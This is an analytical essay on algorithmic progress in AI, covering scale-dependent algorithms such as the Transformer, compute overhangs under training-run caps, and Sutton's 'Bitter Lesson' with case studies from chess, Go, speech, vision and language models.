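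A limit that rises every year would let less unused compute build up than a complete stop. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the commentator Zvi quotes a distinction between pausing, which means stepping on the brakes, and pacing, which means avoiding extreme acceleration. Suppose a rule lets the largest training run double each year while the compute that developers can afford grows 4.1 times a year. After five years, they could afford a run about 36 times the limit, compared with 1,160 times if the limit had never risen.

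## Algorithms whose gain grows with compute

Compute growth smooths progress if an old algorithm can match a new idea by using more chips, but makes the eventual jump larger if the old algorithm never can. Many ideas fall between these cases, where the old algorithm keeps improving with more compute but falls further behind what the new one could do with the same chips. Such ideas are scale-dependent algorithms, and the Transformer seems to have been one.

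### The gain as a function of compute

Giving an idea's compute-equivalent gain as a single number implies that the gain is the same for a run of 10¹⁸ FLOP as for one of 10²⁵. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues replace the number with a function, *f*(*C*). The new algorithm achieves with compute *C*/*f*(*C*) what the old one achieves with *C*.

The scaling laws of the two algorithms determine the shape of this function. Suppose the part of the loss above the floor shrinks in proportion to *C*^−*p* with the old algorithm and *C*^−*q* with the new one. Setting the two losses equal gives:

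$$f(C) = k\,C^{\gamma} \qquad\qquad \gamma = 1 - \frac{p}{q}$$

Here *k* is a constant. If *p* and *q* are equal, extra compute helps both algorithms equally, so *γ* (gamma) is 0 and the gain is the same at every scale. If *q* is larger than *p*, the gain grows with compute. For example, if *p* is 0.065 and *q* is 0.1, *γ* is 0.35, and each tenfold increase in compute makes the gain about 2.2 times as large.

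A scale-dependent algorithm can look bad in a small trial. If *γ* is 0.35 and the gain is 10 at 10²² FLOP, the gain at 10¹⁸ FLOP is only 0.4, so the new algorithm needs 2.5 times as much compute as the old one. A laboratory that tested the idea only at 10¹⁸ FLOP would reject it.

The value of *γ* also determines how much a delay in the discovery enlarges the jump. If training compute grows 4.1 times a year and the jump is measured in years of that growth, each year of delay adds *γ* years to the jump. Delay adds nothing when *γ* is 0, and about four months per year when *γ* is 0.35. When *γ* is 1, the old algorithm gains nothing from extra chips, so each year of delay adds a full year, as in a hardware overhang.

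### Experiments on small models

Gundlach and colleagues began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component at a time. They used a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measured how much compute each variant needed to reach the same loss. The choice of optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training, made a 1.67-fold difference. Moving normalisation, a step that keeps the network's internal values in a stable range, from after each block to before it gave a 1.87-fold gain. A newer way of encoding word order gave a 1.44-fold gain, and a newer activation function gave a 1.17-fold gain. Common learning-rate schedules differed by less than 5%.

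The combined gain from these changes was smaller than the product of their separate gains. The product implied that a modern Transformer should be 3.55 times as efficient as one resembling the 2017 original, but the measured gain was 1.33. From an LSTM to the modern Transformer, the product was 21.7 and the measured gain was 7.9. The researchers suspect that removing a part from a design built around it hurts performance more than adding the part originally helped. If so, multiplying the separate effects of many small ideas overstates their combined contribution.

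The researchers then trained Transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach a lower loss of 4.4. The modern and early Transformers, by contrast, improved with compute at almost the same rate, so the changes after 2017 appear to give a roughly constant gain.

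The other scale-dependent change in the study is the move to Chinchilla's balance between model size and amount of training text. The researchers calculated this gain from published scaling laws instead of running an experiment. The older rule, which Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, works about as well as Chinchilla's near the model sizes it was based on, but wastes more compute as models grow. The calculation assumes that developers followed the two rules, and for many models nobody outside the company knows whether they did.

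The table shows the combined effect of these changes when the researchers extend their curves to the compute of notable models in 2023. The shares are on a log scale because the gains multiply.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of total | Effect of more compute on the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer, with the Kaplan rule | 352-fold | 72% | grows |
| Kaplan rule to Chinchilla rule | 3.7-fold | 16% | grows at large scale |
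| Other changes, including mixture of experts | about 2.6-fold | 12% | none assumed |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 100% | |

The two scale-dependent changes therefore account for 88% of the total, while all the tested changes together give less than a tenfold gain in small models. A developer with a small budget got far less from the same decade of ideas than one at the frontier.

Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated a 22,000-fold gain by 2023, about 6.5 times the estimate by Gundlach and colleagues. The latter left out two sources of gain: better training data, which they think may account for up to 3-fold, and better tokenisers (the programs that split text into pieces for the model), which they put at about 1.7-fold. Together these would close most of the gap. But if Parker Whitfill's criticism is right, the 22,000-fold estimate is about ten times too high, so matching it would only weakly confirm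 Gundlach and colleagues' result.

Some writers still quote the study's first version, which put the efficiency gain at 6,930-fold by 2023 and 21,400-fold by 2025. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) uses that version and reports that if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain by 2025 would have been only 155-fold, with efficiency doubling about every 13 months instead of every 7. The 21,400-fold and 155-fold figures are out of date, because the current version's total for 2023 is less than half of the first version's.

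### How far to trust the extrapolation

The largest training runs in the study used roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The first version put the 2023 level at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, about 65,000 times as much, and extrapolating that far turns a small error in an exponent into a large error in the estimate. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the LSTM's and the Transformer's exponents, the estimated total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Even the lowest estimate far exceeds the gain in small models. The experiments therefore support the claim that the Transformer's gain grew with compute more strongly than they support any particular figure at the frontier.

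The LSTMs may also have done worse than they could have. The researchers tuned the learning rate as carefully for LSTMs as for Transformers, and improved the LSTMs considerably by dropping a technique that prevents overfitting, which is a minor problem with so much training text. But the field took years to learn how to scale Transformers well, and there is very little published work on scaling LSTMs. The study also used a plain single-layer LSTM and left out later variants. If somebody found settings that let LSTMs scale as steeply as Transformers, the gain from using Transformers would stop growing with compute.

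Droppo and Elibol found in 2021 that Transformers also scaled more steeply than LSTMs in speech models, which makes bad tuning a less likely explanation. But several other studies found that changing the architecture or optimiser hardly affected the exponent. These findings are compatible if most changes give a constant gain and the Transformer was an exception.

Cunningham and colleagues mention in passing that the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which they attribute to better algorithms. This is harder to reconcile with slow progress at small scale, since it amounts to about 2.5-fold a year at a fixed and fairly low level of performance. The switch from LSTMs can't account for any of it, because GPT-2 was already a Transformer. Some of the gain may not be a reduction in FLOP, because an algorithm can also save time by using a chip's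 capacity better. Even so, 700-fold is so far above the 1.33-fold gain measured for post-2017 changes that the experiments probably left out a lot of useful work.

Better data could be part of what Gundlach and colleagues missed, since they did not experiment with data. Their 88% is a share of the gains they counted, so it is little evidence of how much data contributed. Patel and Han argued in September 2026 that most progress in pre-training comes from data, much as Millidge had argued in 2025. Gundlach and colleagues cite one large comparison in which the researchers claim a tenfold efficiency gain for their own dataset, although most of the common web datasets they compared were within a factor of 3 of one another.

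Gains from better data may also shrink as compute grows. According to Forethought, *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* reports that removing poor text from the training set helps small runs but hurts performance when compute is large enough. A developer who postponed such an improvement would therefore get a smaller jump from it.

Mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each piece of text, could change the estimate in the opposite direction. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant twofold gain. Forethought cites two later papers, one estimating a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰. The estimates differ widely, but both papers find that the gain grows with compute. If they are right, even more of the progress since 2017 depended on scale.

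None of these measurements covers reinforcement learning, the method of rewarding a model for correct answers that produced the reasoning models. Its gain may depend on scale, because a model that solves a problem once in ten attempts gives training a hundred times as many successes to reinforce as one that solves it once in a thousand. Forethought also reports that small models stop improving at a much lower level than large ones. But nobody has measured how the gain changes with compute. Measuring it would be difficult because reinforcement learning comes after several other stages of training, and its main benefit may be on tasks unlike those the model practised.

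### If the Transformer had arrived six years later

The Transformer was published in 2017. At the compute of notable models that year, its gain over the LSTM was about 77-fold, equal to 3.1 years of compute growth. At 2023 compute, the gain was 352-fold, or 4.2 years. If the Transformer had been found six years later, in 2023, the jump would therefore have been larger, but only by about 1.1 years of compute growth.

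The two figures are comparable only if they refer to the same algorithms. The 352-fold gain is for an early Transformer, without the improvements made after 2017. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* doesn't specify which version the 77-fold figure is for, but its fitted curves imply a gain of roughly 87-fold for the early Transformer at 2017 compute and 135-fold for the modern one. The 77-fold figure is closer to the first, so it appears to describe the early version too.

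The 2023 figure also reflects a poor division of compute between model size and training data. Under the Kaplan rule, an early Transformer at that scale uses 3.7 times as much compute as it needs. With a better division, its gain over the LSTM would have been about 1,300-fold, or 5.1 years. How much the delay enlarged the jump would therefore have depended on whether researchers also knew how to scale the new design when they found it.

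The figure for 2017 may be too high. It is above the whole range of Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate for the Transformer, and Gundlach and colleagues also cite Sanderson and colleagues' estimate of a 20- to 50-fold gain at around 10¹⁹ FLOP. If the gain in 2017 was smaller and the growth afterwards was the same, the jump would have been smaller in both years, but the delay would have added just as much to it.

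The jump is bigger than these figures indicate if it is measured by the compute an LSTM would need to catch up. A 77-fold gain means that a Transformer could match the best LSTM of 2017 with one seventy-seventh of the compute. But if a developer trained a Transformer with the full 2017 budget, an LSTM would need more than 77 times that budget to match it, because the Transformer's advantage widens as the LSTM grows. If *γ* is 0.35, catching up would take almost five years of compute growth instead of 3.1. If the gain were constant, the two measures would be equal.

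### Larger gains are easier to notice

The example assumes that the Transformer could have stayed undiscovered while compute kept growing. Forethought gives a reason to doubt this. A new idea has to beat an old algorithm that researchers have spent years tuning, which is easier when the new idea's gain is larger. If that gain grows with compute, an undiscovered idea becomes both more valuable and easier to notice. In a world that reached 2026 without Transformers, a good one might have been 1,000 times as efficient as an LSTM and a badly built one 100 times, so researchers would have noticed either.

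Which effect dominates depends on what is delaying the discovery. Suppose researchers already have the idea but adopt it only when trials show a threefold gain, because careful tuning of the old algorithm can hide anything smaller. Suppose also that *γ* is 0.35 and each trial uses a thousandth of the compute of a final run. When the idea passes the threshold, its gain in a final run is about 34-fold, equal to 2.5 years of compute growth. If trials used a tenth of the final run's compute, researchers would notice the idea earlier, and the jump would equal about 16 months of compute growth. In either case, the size of the jump depends on how much smaller trials are than final runs, not on the calendar year, and faster compute growth only brings the discovery forward.

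If nobody has thought of an idea, researchers cannot notice its gain in a trial. The jump then grows by about four months for each year of delay, unless more compute also helps researchers think of the idea.

The Transformer was probably closer to this second case. In the experiments it was several times as efficient as an LSTM even in runs that used very little compute by today's standards, so researchers who tried a well-built version should have seen a clear benefit. That suggests the hard part was thinking of the design or getting it to work. But the comparison overstates how easily researchers in 2017 could have seen the benefit, because Gundlach and colleagues could use training methods developed later.

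Forethought suggests that each increase in compute also brings new ideas within reach, because some algorithms may be useless below a certain scale and useful above it. This could smooth progress if there are many new ideas and each brings a modest gain. But past progress would then be a poor guide to future progress, since the algorithms available at 10³² FLOP may not be as numerous or as valuable as those available at 10²⁷.

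This matters for plans to let compute grow while holding algorithms back. Forethought discusses one such plan, *AI 2040*, in which the largest training runs would grow from 10²⁶ to 10³² FLOP by 2035 while algorithms improved more slowly than now. Over that range, a gain with a *γ* of 0.35 becomes about 126 times as large. It would be hard to keep thousands of researchers from noticing an improvement that had grown that much, and if they did miss it for most of the period, the jump when they found it would be very large.

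### Progress relative to a baseline

Suppose developers invent nothing after the mixture-of-experts Transformer and simply train it on more compute each year. According to Gundlach and colleagues, its gain over an LSTM would grow by about 63% a year. Its gain over an ordinary Transformer would stay at twofold, so measured against that baseline algorithms would not be improving at all. Both measurements are correct, even though nobody has had a new idea in either case. (The second assumes that mixture of experts has a constant gain, which the later papers dispute.)

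Measuring progress against an old algorithm can therefore make compute growth look like a stream of new ideas. Compute grew at a fairly steady rate, so the gain from one large idea would have grown steadily too. A smooth trend in measured algorithmic progress could hide a few large discoveries.

The earlier estimate that progress would continue at 56% of its usual pace during a drought of ideas assumed that the whole threefold yearly gain from algorithms came from new ideas. But if 1.63-fold of it comes from using existing algorithms at larger scale, new ideas contribute about 1.8-fold. Effective compute would then still grow 6.7-fold a year during a drought, which is 76% of the usual pace. If compute stopped growing instead, progress would continue at 24% of its usual pace rather than 44%, because the scale-dependent part of algorithmic progress would stop too.

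These percentages are illustrative, because they apply a growth rate measured against LSTMs to an estimate from a different study. They are more likely to fit the years just after 2017 than the present, because developers have now used Transformers for years. The Transformer's growing advantage over LSTMs doesn't make this year's Transformers better than last year's at the same amount of compute.

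More recent data can't settle how much of the gain from algorithms depends on scale. In their *Rosetta Stone* paper, Ho and colleagues estimated a sixfold yearly gain, assuming the same rate at every scale. They note that the rate might be faster at 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10²¹, but they didn't have enough data to check.

Their three generations of LLaMA models show no sign of steeper scaling over time, since the newest has the shallowest slope. This is weak evidence against a general trend towards scale-dependent algorithms, because each generation has only four models and Ho and colleagues distrust the LLaMA 3.1 result. All three generations are also Transformers, so Gundlach and colleagues wouldn't expect much change between them.

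### Ideas that wait for compute

So far the new algorithm has come late and the compute has been waiting for it. The reverse can happen too. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version in an appendix, where they replace the usual product of algorithms and training compute with:

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

*C* is again capability, *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. When *A* is smaller than *T*, capability is the product of *A* and *T*, so it rises in proportion to algorithm quality. Once *A* exceeds *T*, capability stays at *T*² even if the algorithms improve further.

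Suppose *T* is 10. Raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing. If training compute then grows 4.1-fold a year, capability rises almost 17-fold in the first year, because more compute also lets developers use more of the new ideas. After about 3.3 years, *T* reaches 1,000 and the ideas have their full effect. A sudden burst of insight would therefore cause a few years of fast progress without a jump. If the same ideas had arrived after *T* reached 1,000, capability would have risen 100-fold at once.

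Cunningham and colleagues use the formula to show what might happen if AI systems took over much of the research on algorithms. Even a great improvement in algorithms would have a limited effect until developers had enough training compute to use them. They say that Gundlach and colleagues have shown conclusively that the simple product is wrong. Experiments on models with at most 29 million parameters can't support a claim that strong about frontier models, but they are a good reason not to assume the product is right.

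If algorithms depend on scale in this way, a limit on training runs would be more effective than it looks. Forethought considers a proposed international agreement that would cap runs at 10²⁴ FLOP. The agreement's drafters also wanted to restrict research on algorithms, partly because the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. Forethought argues that this rate is too high for a world where compute has stopped growing, so the case for restricting research is weaker. If efficiency doubled every 13 months, three years of research under a cap would improve it about 7-fold, compared with 27-fold at the usual rate. The 13-month figure comes from the study's first version and includes the switch to Transformers, so future progress could be slower.

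However, as Cunningham and colleagues themselves point out, developers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because they were paying for large runs. Nobody has much reason to look for an algorithm that works only with a million times more compute than exists, and nobody could test one. Likewise, a lasting shortage of compute would give researchers a reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as many academic laboratories do now. Past progress at small scale would then understate what researchers could achieve if compute stayed scarce.

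DeepSeek-V3, with its tenfold saving in compute, is a partial test. DeepSeek trained it on H800 chips, which Nvidia had weakened to comply with American export controls. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. It also compresses the information it stores about earlier text, and DeepSeek did much of the training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which chips process faster. Some of these methods reduce the number of operations and others make each operation faster, so counting FLOP captures only part of the saving.

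The result supports the idea that scarcity redirects research, since DeepSeek had an obvious reason to use less compute. But V3 was still a large run. It used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, judging by its size and the 14.8 trillion tokens it trained on, which is more than 200 times the 2023 level in the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' study. DeepSeek could therefore use the Transformer and mixture of experts at a scale where both may give large gains. V3 shows that a developer can keep up for a while with a tenth of its rivals' compute. It gives little evidence about what a laboratory could do with a thousandth, or about how long progress would continue if nobody's compute were growing.

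## The bitter lesson as a case study

The best-known case for preferring algorithms whose gain grows with compute is Rich Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit compute had been the most effective by a large margin. He called the lesson bitter because it disappointed researchers who had spent years building their own understanding of a task into their programs.

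### Sutton's argument

Put as premises, the argument is:

1. Compute gets exponentially cheaper, so far more of it becomes available soon after a typical research project ends.
2. Building human knowledge of a task into a program helps at once, but the benefit levels off.
3. Search and learning keep improving as compute grows.
4. In practice the two approaches compete, because they take up the same researchers' time and built-in knowledge makes programs harder to scale.
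5. General methods therefore win in the end.

The fourth premise is easy to underrate. Suppose that knowledge of a task saves nine-tenths of the compute at every scale and combines freely with search and learning. A developer should then use both, and would be 1.6 years of compute growth ahead of a rival who used only search and learning. Sutton accepts that this is possible in principle. He told Patel in *Richard Sutton*, a podcast interview from September 2025, that researchers could always have started with human knowledge and then scaled up, but in practice they became locked into the knowledge. He also called the lesson an empirical observation about 70 years of history, which needn't hold for the next 70.

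Sutton doesn't make the stronger claim that people often cite the essay for, that insight doesn't matter and developers need only buy chips. In another podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he said that AI does need "fancy algorithms", provided they scale with compute. Beren (2026), in *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems*, adds that getting better results from a bigger model takes a lot of tacit skill, though he warns that his account rests mostly on a practitioner's intuition.

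Econlib concluded in early 2026 that chips and the people who design training methods remain complements, because human insight has moved from encoding intelligence directly to guiding systems that learn. One reader replied that calling for better learning algorithms does not refute Sutton. Both can be right, because Sutton's argument is about which insights last, not how many more insights AI needs.

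### Chess

In February 1996 Garry Kasparov, the world champion, beat IBM's chess computer Deep Blue 4–2. IBM upgraded the machine, and in May 1997 it beat him 3½–2½. Internet Chess Club (2025) reports that the 1996 machine had 256 specialised chips and examined 200 million positions a second, though other accounts give that speed for the 1997 machine.

Deep Blue worked mainly by searching through possible moves and replies. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so searching every line one half-move deeper takes about 35 times as much work. Alpha-beta pruning, which skips lines that one of the players would never allow, can reduce this factor to about 6, the square root of 35. At 200 million positions a second, a search with this much pruning would reach a depth of about 13 half-moves in three minutes. More compute always adds depth, but slowly. If compute grew by a factor of 4.1 each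 year, a program would gain one half-move about every 15 months.

Deep Blue also contained a lot of chess knowledge. IBM's engineers programmed it to score positions using about 8,000 features, and grandmasters helped prepare its openings. It is therefore a clear example of search beating programs that used knowledge to avoid searching, but not of a program without human knowledge.

The wider record of chess programs stayed on trend after the match. AI Impacts found no ten-year discontinuity in ratings from a Swedish association, which tests programs on standard hardware and so doesn't rate Deep Blue. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, the match doesn't prove that Deep Blue deserved a higher rating than Kasparov, and the best machine rating passed the best human one only in 2006. If Deep Blue was about as strong as Kasparov, IBM's special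 chips brought that standard of play forward by about nine years.

The Swedish ratings show one notable jump, in 2008, equal to four years of progress. The testers switched to a faster computer just as a much better program, Rybka 3, appeared, and the effects of these two causes are hard to separate. The average program on the list gained 120 points at that time.

### Go

Go has far more legal moves than chess, so search alone works poorly. For decades programmers tried to use knowledge of the game to avoid searching, and Sutton thinks those efforts were irrelevant or worse. DeepMind's AlphaGo combined search with two neural networks. One suggested promising moves and the other estimated who was winning, so the program could search only a few lines of play and stop each one early. DeepMind first trained AlphaGo to imitate human games and then had it improve by playing against itself.

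AlphaGo beat the European champion 5–0 in 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 in 2016. The strength of Go programs had jumped, but people disagree about how much. Some commentators put AlphaGo at least a decade ahead of the trend. But the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in 2011 and predicted superhuman play by 2015, only about a year too early. Progress slowed between his forecast and AlphaGo, so the jump looked bigger to anyone who extrapolated from those slow years.

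Compute also accounted for some of the jump. Future of Life Institute's *AlphaGo and AI Progress* notes that deep learning was already improving Go programs before AlphaGo, which narrows the gap but doesn't close it. It also notes that the ratings of AlphaGo's variants depended on their hardware. In DeepMind's tests, a version with a single GPU rated almost 1,000 points below one with 280. The older programs came from small teams with ordinary computers. Sutton also told Patel that AlphaGo was in some sense a scaled-up TD-Gammon with a further innovation in how it searched. TD-Gammon was a backgammon program from the early 1990s that used reinforcement learning.

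According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, in May 2017, and DeepMind revealed AlphaGo Zero that October. Unlike earlier versions, AlphaGo Zero did not learn from human games, use hand-designed descriptions of positions or play out quick simulated games to judge them. It still used the rules, tree search and the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position does not change its meaning. A single network now both suggested moves and judged positions.

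DeepMind reported that the program played 4.9 million games against itself in three days and ran 1,600 simulations for every move. At about 200 moves a game, that is roughly 1.6 trillion simulations. The program used much less compute to play a match than AlphaGo had against Lee Sedol, running on four of Google's AI chips instead of 48.

DeepMind also trained the same kind of network on human games for comparison. That network was stronger at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but within 24 hours the self-taught network was beating it. Among these cases, this comparison is the closest to a controlled test of Sutton's second and third premises, and it supports both.

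However, discarding human knowledge supplied only a small part of the improvement. DeepMind rated the version that beat Lee Sedol at 3,739. Its successor, AlphaGo Master, reached 4,858 by early 2017 with almost the same learning method as AlphaGo Zero, but still started from human games. A larger AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185 after 40 days of training. About three-quarters of the gain since the Lee Sedol match therefore came before DeepMind removed the human knowledge. AlphaGo Zero, the program Yudkowsky cited against Hanson, did not exceed the pace of improvement of DeepMind's earlier programs, though both it and Master were far stronger than any other developer's program.

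### Speech, images and language

Sutton cites a speech recognition competition that DARPA, the American military research agency, sponsored in the 1970s. Some entrants relied on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a series of unobserved states, such as parts of a speech sound, each likely to produce certain noises. Training estimates the model's probabilities from recordings, and a search finds the words most likely to have produced a new recording.

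The statistical methods won, and Sutton says they came to dominate language processing gradually, over decades. That is more like a change in the rate of progress than a jump, but he gives no error rates that would settle the question. Deep learning later took speech recognition further in the same direction. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) found in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* that errors fall as a power law of the amount of training data, in speech recognition and other fields.

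In computer vision, programmers used to specify which features of an image to look for, such as edges. AlexNet learned its features from 1.2 million labelled photographs. An earlier system, LeNet, had used the same basic design, the convolutional network, by 1998, but nobody then had enough labelled images or cheap enough compute to take it much further. Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's developers, told Patel in a podcast interview that they had needed only two GPUs (*Ilya Sutskever*, November 2025).

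AlexNet produced a sudden drop in image-recognition errors and faster progress afterwards. The best entry in the annual ImageNet contest had an error rate of 28.2% in 2010, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*. AlexNet reached 16.4% in 2012, and no other entry had got below 25% by then. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimates that the drop equalled 3 years of progress at the earlier pace if progress is measured by the error rate, 4 years if it is measured by the logarithm of the error rate, and 6 years if it is measured by the reciprocal. Errors had been falling by less than 10% a year before AlexNet. Afterwards they fell by about 40% a year until 2015, when a much deeper network called ResNet reached 3.6%.

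With language models, the important discovery was that scaling up worked at all. Before the 2020s, most AI researchers were looking for better architectures, according to Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) then showed that performance improves smoothly with model size, data and compute, as long as none of the three is a bottleneck. It also found that the best use of a fixed compute budget is to train a very large model and end training long before it stops improving. Measured capabilities have shown no large jump since 2023, though their rate of improvement may have roughly doubled in 2024 with the arrival of reasoning models.

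### Two kinds of insight

The cases involve two kinds of insight. Knowledge of a task, such as which chess openings are sound, tends to replace compute, because it gives the program an answer it would otherwise have to search for or learn. Insight into general methods, such as how to train a deep network, tends to make compute more valuable, because it lets a program use more compute to get better results.

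Suppose a program's score is *k* × *C*^*p*, where *C* is compute. Knowledge of the task raises *k*, which saves the same fraction of compute at every scale. A better general method raises *p*, so its advantage grows with compute.

Many insights don't fit this scheme neatly. Hestness and colleagues found that better model designs lowered the error without changing the exponent, so an insight can be general and still give only a constant gain. The Transformer seems to have been an exception. Conversely, some knowledge of a task, such as the symmetry of the Go board, does no harm at any scale.

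A commenter on a blog post by the roboticist Rodney Brooks suggests that knowledge encoded in a program will last if it rules out incorrect solutions without ruling out correct ones. The Go board is always symmetric, so a program loses nothing by assuming it is. A library of openings helps a weak program by steering it towards moves that masters approve of, but it limits a strong one by also steering it away from better moves that nobody has found.

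### A worked crossover

Suppose that a knowledge-based method scores 10 × *C*^0.1 and a general method scores *C*^0.2, and that compute starts at 1. The knowledge-based method is ten times as good at the start. The two meet when *C*^0.1 equals 10:

$$10\,C^{0.1} = C^{0.2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad C = 10^{10}$$

Both then score 100. This takes about 16 years if compute grows by a factor of 4.1 each year, but would take 66 years if compute only doubled every two years.

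The rival's lead over the general method grows from 9 points at the start to 25 after about 11 years, then disappears in the next five. Anyone comparing the scores each year would see the general method fall further behind for more than a decade. The ratio of the rival's score to the general method's gives much better warning, because it shrinks steadily from 10 to 1.

Developers who switch at the crossing see no jump, because both methods score 100 there, but their growth rate rises from 15% to 33% a year. If they switch five years late, the knowledge-based method scores about 202 and the general method 410, so switching doubles their score at once. The old method would have taken another five years to double its score, so this is a five-year discontinuity, and in this example each year of delay adds a year to the jump.

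Knowledge of a task can therefore contribute to sudden progress by making the value of a better method harder to see. It keeps the best available score fairly high while compute grows, even though another method could use that compute better. Developers may switch late because they are attached to their approach, as Sutton suggests, or because nobody has invented the general method or tried it at a large enough scale.

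Predicting the crossing would be difficult even for researchers who had both methods. If the general method's exponent is 0.18 instead of 0.2, the crossing comes after about 20 years, and if it is 0.22, after less than 14. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a literature survey that found scaling-law estimates hard to reproduce, and unreliable when based on small models. Small models are the only ones researchers can afford to train with an unproven method.

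### How much human design remains

A week after Sutton's essay appeared, Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that general methods merely move human ingenuity elsewhere. His main example was the convolutional network. Its designers built in the fact that an object can appear anywhere in a picture, and Brooks thought that a network that had to learn this would need many orders of magnitude more compute. He also argued that people who collect and label millions of training images are building in knowledge, just as people who write rules do.

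The first example has turned out partly in Sutton's favour. In 2020 researchers at Google classified photographs with Transformers, which assume much less about images than convolutional networks do. The Transformers did slightly worse than convolutional networks when trained on about a million images, but better when trained on up to 300 million. The convolutional networks' built-in knowledge did replace data and compute, as Brooks said, but with enough of both it was no longer an advantage.

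Brooks's point about data looks stronger now than it did in 2019, since much of the measured algorithmic progress in language models probably came from better training text. In 2026, GPT-6 Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 with a harness that preserved its earlier reasoning, which shows how much also depends on design outside the model. But this doesn't contradict Sutton's premises, because preserving earlier reasoning is a general technique that uses no knowledge of any particular game.

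Brooks also attacked the first premise. Moore's law was slowing, and he reported that some computer architects saw the doubling time for compute on a single chip moving from one year to 20. Training compute nevertheless kept growing, by 4.1 times a year, which multiplies it more than 19,000 times over seven years. This has been expensive, as Brooks warned, and frontier training is now far beyond the means of a university department. Sutton attributed the growth to the falling cost of compute, but much of it has come from rising budgets, which can't grow this fast forever. If compute grew more slowly, knowledge of particular tasks would stay useful for longer.

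### Hardware and diminishing returns

The AI researcher Sara Hooker has raised two further objections. The first is the hardware lottery, which MBI Deep Dives' *Scaling Law Skepticism* summarises as the view that AI progress often depends on what runs best on available hardware rather than on which idea is best. AlexNet is an example, since its developers used chips that were designed for video games but happen to suit neural networks. The Transformer also succeeded partly because of such chips.

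Sutton's argument is consistent with this, because it requires only that the winning method scale, not that it be the best possible. But a method is then general only relative to the machines of its time. Some ideas that have lost so far might scale better on different hardware. If somebody built that hardware, progress could change direction, but a sudden jump would be less likely, because there would be little hardware overhang at first.

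The second objection is about diminishing returns. *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (Hooker, 2025) argues that the relationship between training compute and performance is highly uncertain and changing quickly. Small models now routinely beat much larger ones. For example, Meta's Llama-3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (Dubach) reports that Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of the parameters. Hooker finds the same trend across two years of submissions to a public leaderboard. She credits techniques that add little training compute, such as training models to follow instructions or to reason step by step. She also notes that scaling laws reliably predict only how well a model predicts text, not how well it does useful tasks.

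However, the number of parameters is a poor measure of training compute. Llama-3 8B has about one twenty-second as many parameters as Falcon 180B, but Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, compared with 3.5 trillion for Falcon. Training it therefore took about a fifth as much compute. That is still a gain in efficiency, but a much smaller one than the difference in size suggests. Llama-3 8B also took almost twice as much compute to train as BLOOM, which was trained on only 366 billion tokens.

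Diminishing returns are compatible with Sutton's argument. The general method in the worked example needs 32 times as much compute to double its score, but it still outperforms the alternative because compute grows exponentially and the alternative's returns are even worse. Hooker's objection would refute the argument only if general methods stopped improving with compute or compute stopped growing.

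The record since Hooker's paper is mixed. Anson Ho observed that models had recently improved without much growth in training compute, which supports her. But the newsletter Transformer attributes the slow growth to a shortage of compute. It says developers didn't have enough to enlarge their pre-training runs while also running experiments and serving customers, so OpenAI released a better reasoning model that took less pre-training than its predecessor. If so, developers relied on new techniques because compute was scarce, which doesn't show that more of it would have been useless. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has also kept rising steadily. The decline Hooker describes therefore appears in one use of compute, the pre-training of ever larger models, but not so far in overall progress.

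### Whether language models fit the lesson

Sutton isn't sure that language models are a success of the bitter lesson, though many people regard them as its greatest one. He told Patel that they clearly use massive compute but also rely on a great deal of human knowledge, since they learn from text that people wrote. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another knowledge-based method that worked well and then reached its limit. In the Sequoia Capital interview, he called them both a positive and a negative example, because they scaled enormously by training on data from the internet, but that data is finite.

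Developers hope to get around this limit with synthetic data, which Sutton calls a big mistake. His former student Khurram Javed argued that a human expert still has to decide which synthetic data is worth generating, so the method scales only as fast as the supply of experts. The interviewer objected that a developer can measure which data improves the model. Javed replied that engineers would still have to generate the data.

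Patel raised a more fundamental objection, asking why a language model couldn't be the starting point for learning from experience. AlphaGo began with human games and then practised against itself until it could beat the best human players. Developers train reasoning models in a similar way, first on human text and then by rewarding correct answers. Sutton replied that starting from human knowledge has always turned out badly in the end. AlphaGo's history only partly supports him. AlphaGo Master started from human games and still became far stronger than any person. AlphaGo Zero, which started without them, was better but came later. Nobody has yet built the equivalent of AlphaGo Zero for language, a system that learns to do general work without any human text.

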